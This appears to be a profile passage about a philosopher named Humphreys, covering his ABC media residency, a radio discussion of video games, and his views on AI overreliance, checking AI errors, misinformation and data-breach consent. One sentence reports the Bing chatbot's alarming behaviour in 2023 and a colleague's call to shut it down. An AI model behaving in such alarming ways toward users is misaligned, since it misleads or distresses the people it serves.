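### The ABC residency and *Soul Search*

In June 2025 the Australian Broadcasting Corporation (ABC) chose Humphreys as one of five humanities researchers for its Top 5 media residency. Each year the scheme places 15 early-career researchers, five each from science, the arts and the humanities, with ABC journalists and producers for two weeks, according to AAANZ's *ABC launches applications for 2026 TOP 5 media residencies*.

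The residency is for academics who want to learn to talk to the public. Unusually, Humphreys had worked in the media before he became a philosopher. He also writes for a general audience, and his UniSC profile lists a weekly blog on AI, technology and ethics.

On 22 January 2026, Humphreys was a guest on *Soul Search*, an ABC programme about religion and spirituality. He and Shane Liesegang spent nearly 55 minutes discussing with the interviewer, Rohan Salmond, whether video games can enrich a life or are a false pleasure, the question Humphreys had examined in his doctorate. Liesegang designed quests for the popular fantasy game *Skyrim* before he became a Jesuit, and later wrote the holy texts of an invented religion for the space game *Starfield* (Humphreys and colleagues).

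### His views on AI in April 2026

By the time UniSC published its feature in April 2026, Humphreys was a regular commentator on AI and ethics. The university describes him as agnostic about whether AI is good or bad, and he called himself "the annoying fence-sitter".

In February 2023, after a week of alarming behaviour by the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine, Humphreys's colleague Mealy said it was time to consider "shutting this experiment down", according to UniSC's *Why the behavior of the Bing search chatbot is a serious threat*. Humphreys's remarks in the feature are much milder, but he is undecided mainly about AI as a whole. He took a side on deadbots and pricing algorithms, and in both cases left it to defenders of the practice to show that it is acceptable.

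He told UniSC that AI "can be very good at simplifying tasks", but he is concerned when it replaces human thought, especially in areas that rest on human values, such as ethics. "There's a risk of outsourcing our thinking," he said.

This worry applies even when the AI is right. Suppose a nurse asks a chatbot whether to report a colleague's mistake, and it gives her good advice. If she follows it without understanding the reasons, she has done the right thing but is no better prepared for the next case. Aristotle, whose account of the good life Humphreys uses, thought that people acquire good judgement by exercising it. But people have always taken moral problems to friends, priests and books. If the chatbot mentions a consideration the nurse had missed and she weighs it herself, it has helped her without doing her thinking for her. Humphreys's student project on AI modelling for moral decisions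 could usefully examine when AI advice helps people reason and when it replaces their reasoning.

He also complains that AI gets a lot wrong, and that the effort of checking and correcting it "often creates a different kind of work altogether". How often this is true depends on the task. For example, an assistant might take a minute to draft a report that would take a person an hour to write. If the draft contains 20 factual claims and each takes four minutes to check, the checking takes 80 minutes and the writer loses time. If each takes one minute, she saves more than half an hour. A programmer who can run an automatic test can check the assistant's work even faster.

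Humphreys's two complaints, about extra work and outsourced thinking, are also in tension. People who check every answer spend more time but are still thinking, while those who stop checking have slipped into what the 2024 paper calls overreliance. As models make fewer mistakes, checking each answer becomes less worthwhile, so the complaint about extra work weakens. But people then have less reason to stay alert, so the risk of outsourced thinking probably grows, and that worry looks likely to last longer.

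Humphreys also says that the volume of AI-generated content online is making it harder to know what is true. His UniSC research biography describes related work on how LLMs reinforce existing social biases and "devalue true information". If convincing text takes almost no effort to produce, readers may stop trusting accurate reports as well as false ones.

His other current research is on ransomware (software that locks an organisation's files until it pays), data breaches and corporate responsibility. He is particularly interested in whether people should give "stronger, more informed consent" to the risk that a company will lose their data. This is a hard question. A patient can hear the risks of an operation and refuse it, but a bank may not know how large the risk of a breach is, and a customer who refuses that risk might have to go without a bank account. Better information would help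 customers who have a real choice of company. For the others, it would matter more what the company must do to protect their data and what it owes them if it fails.
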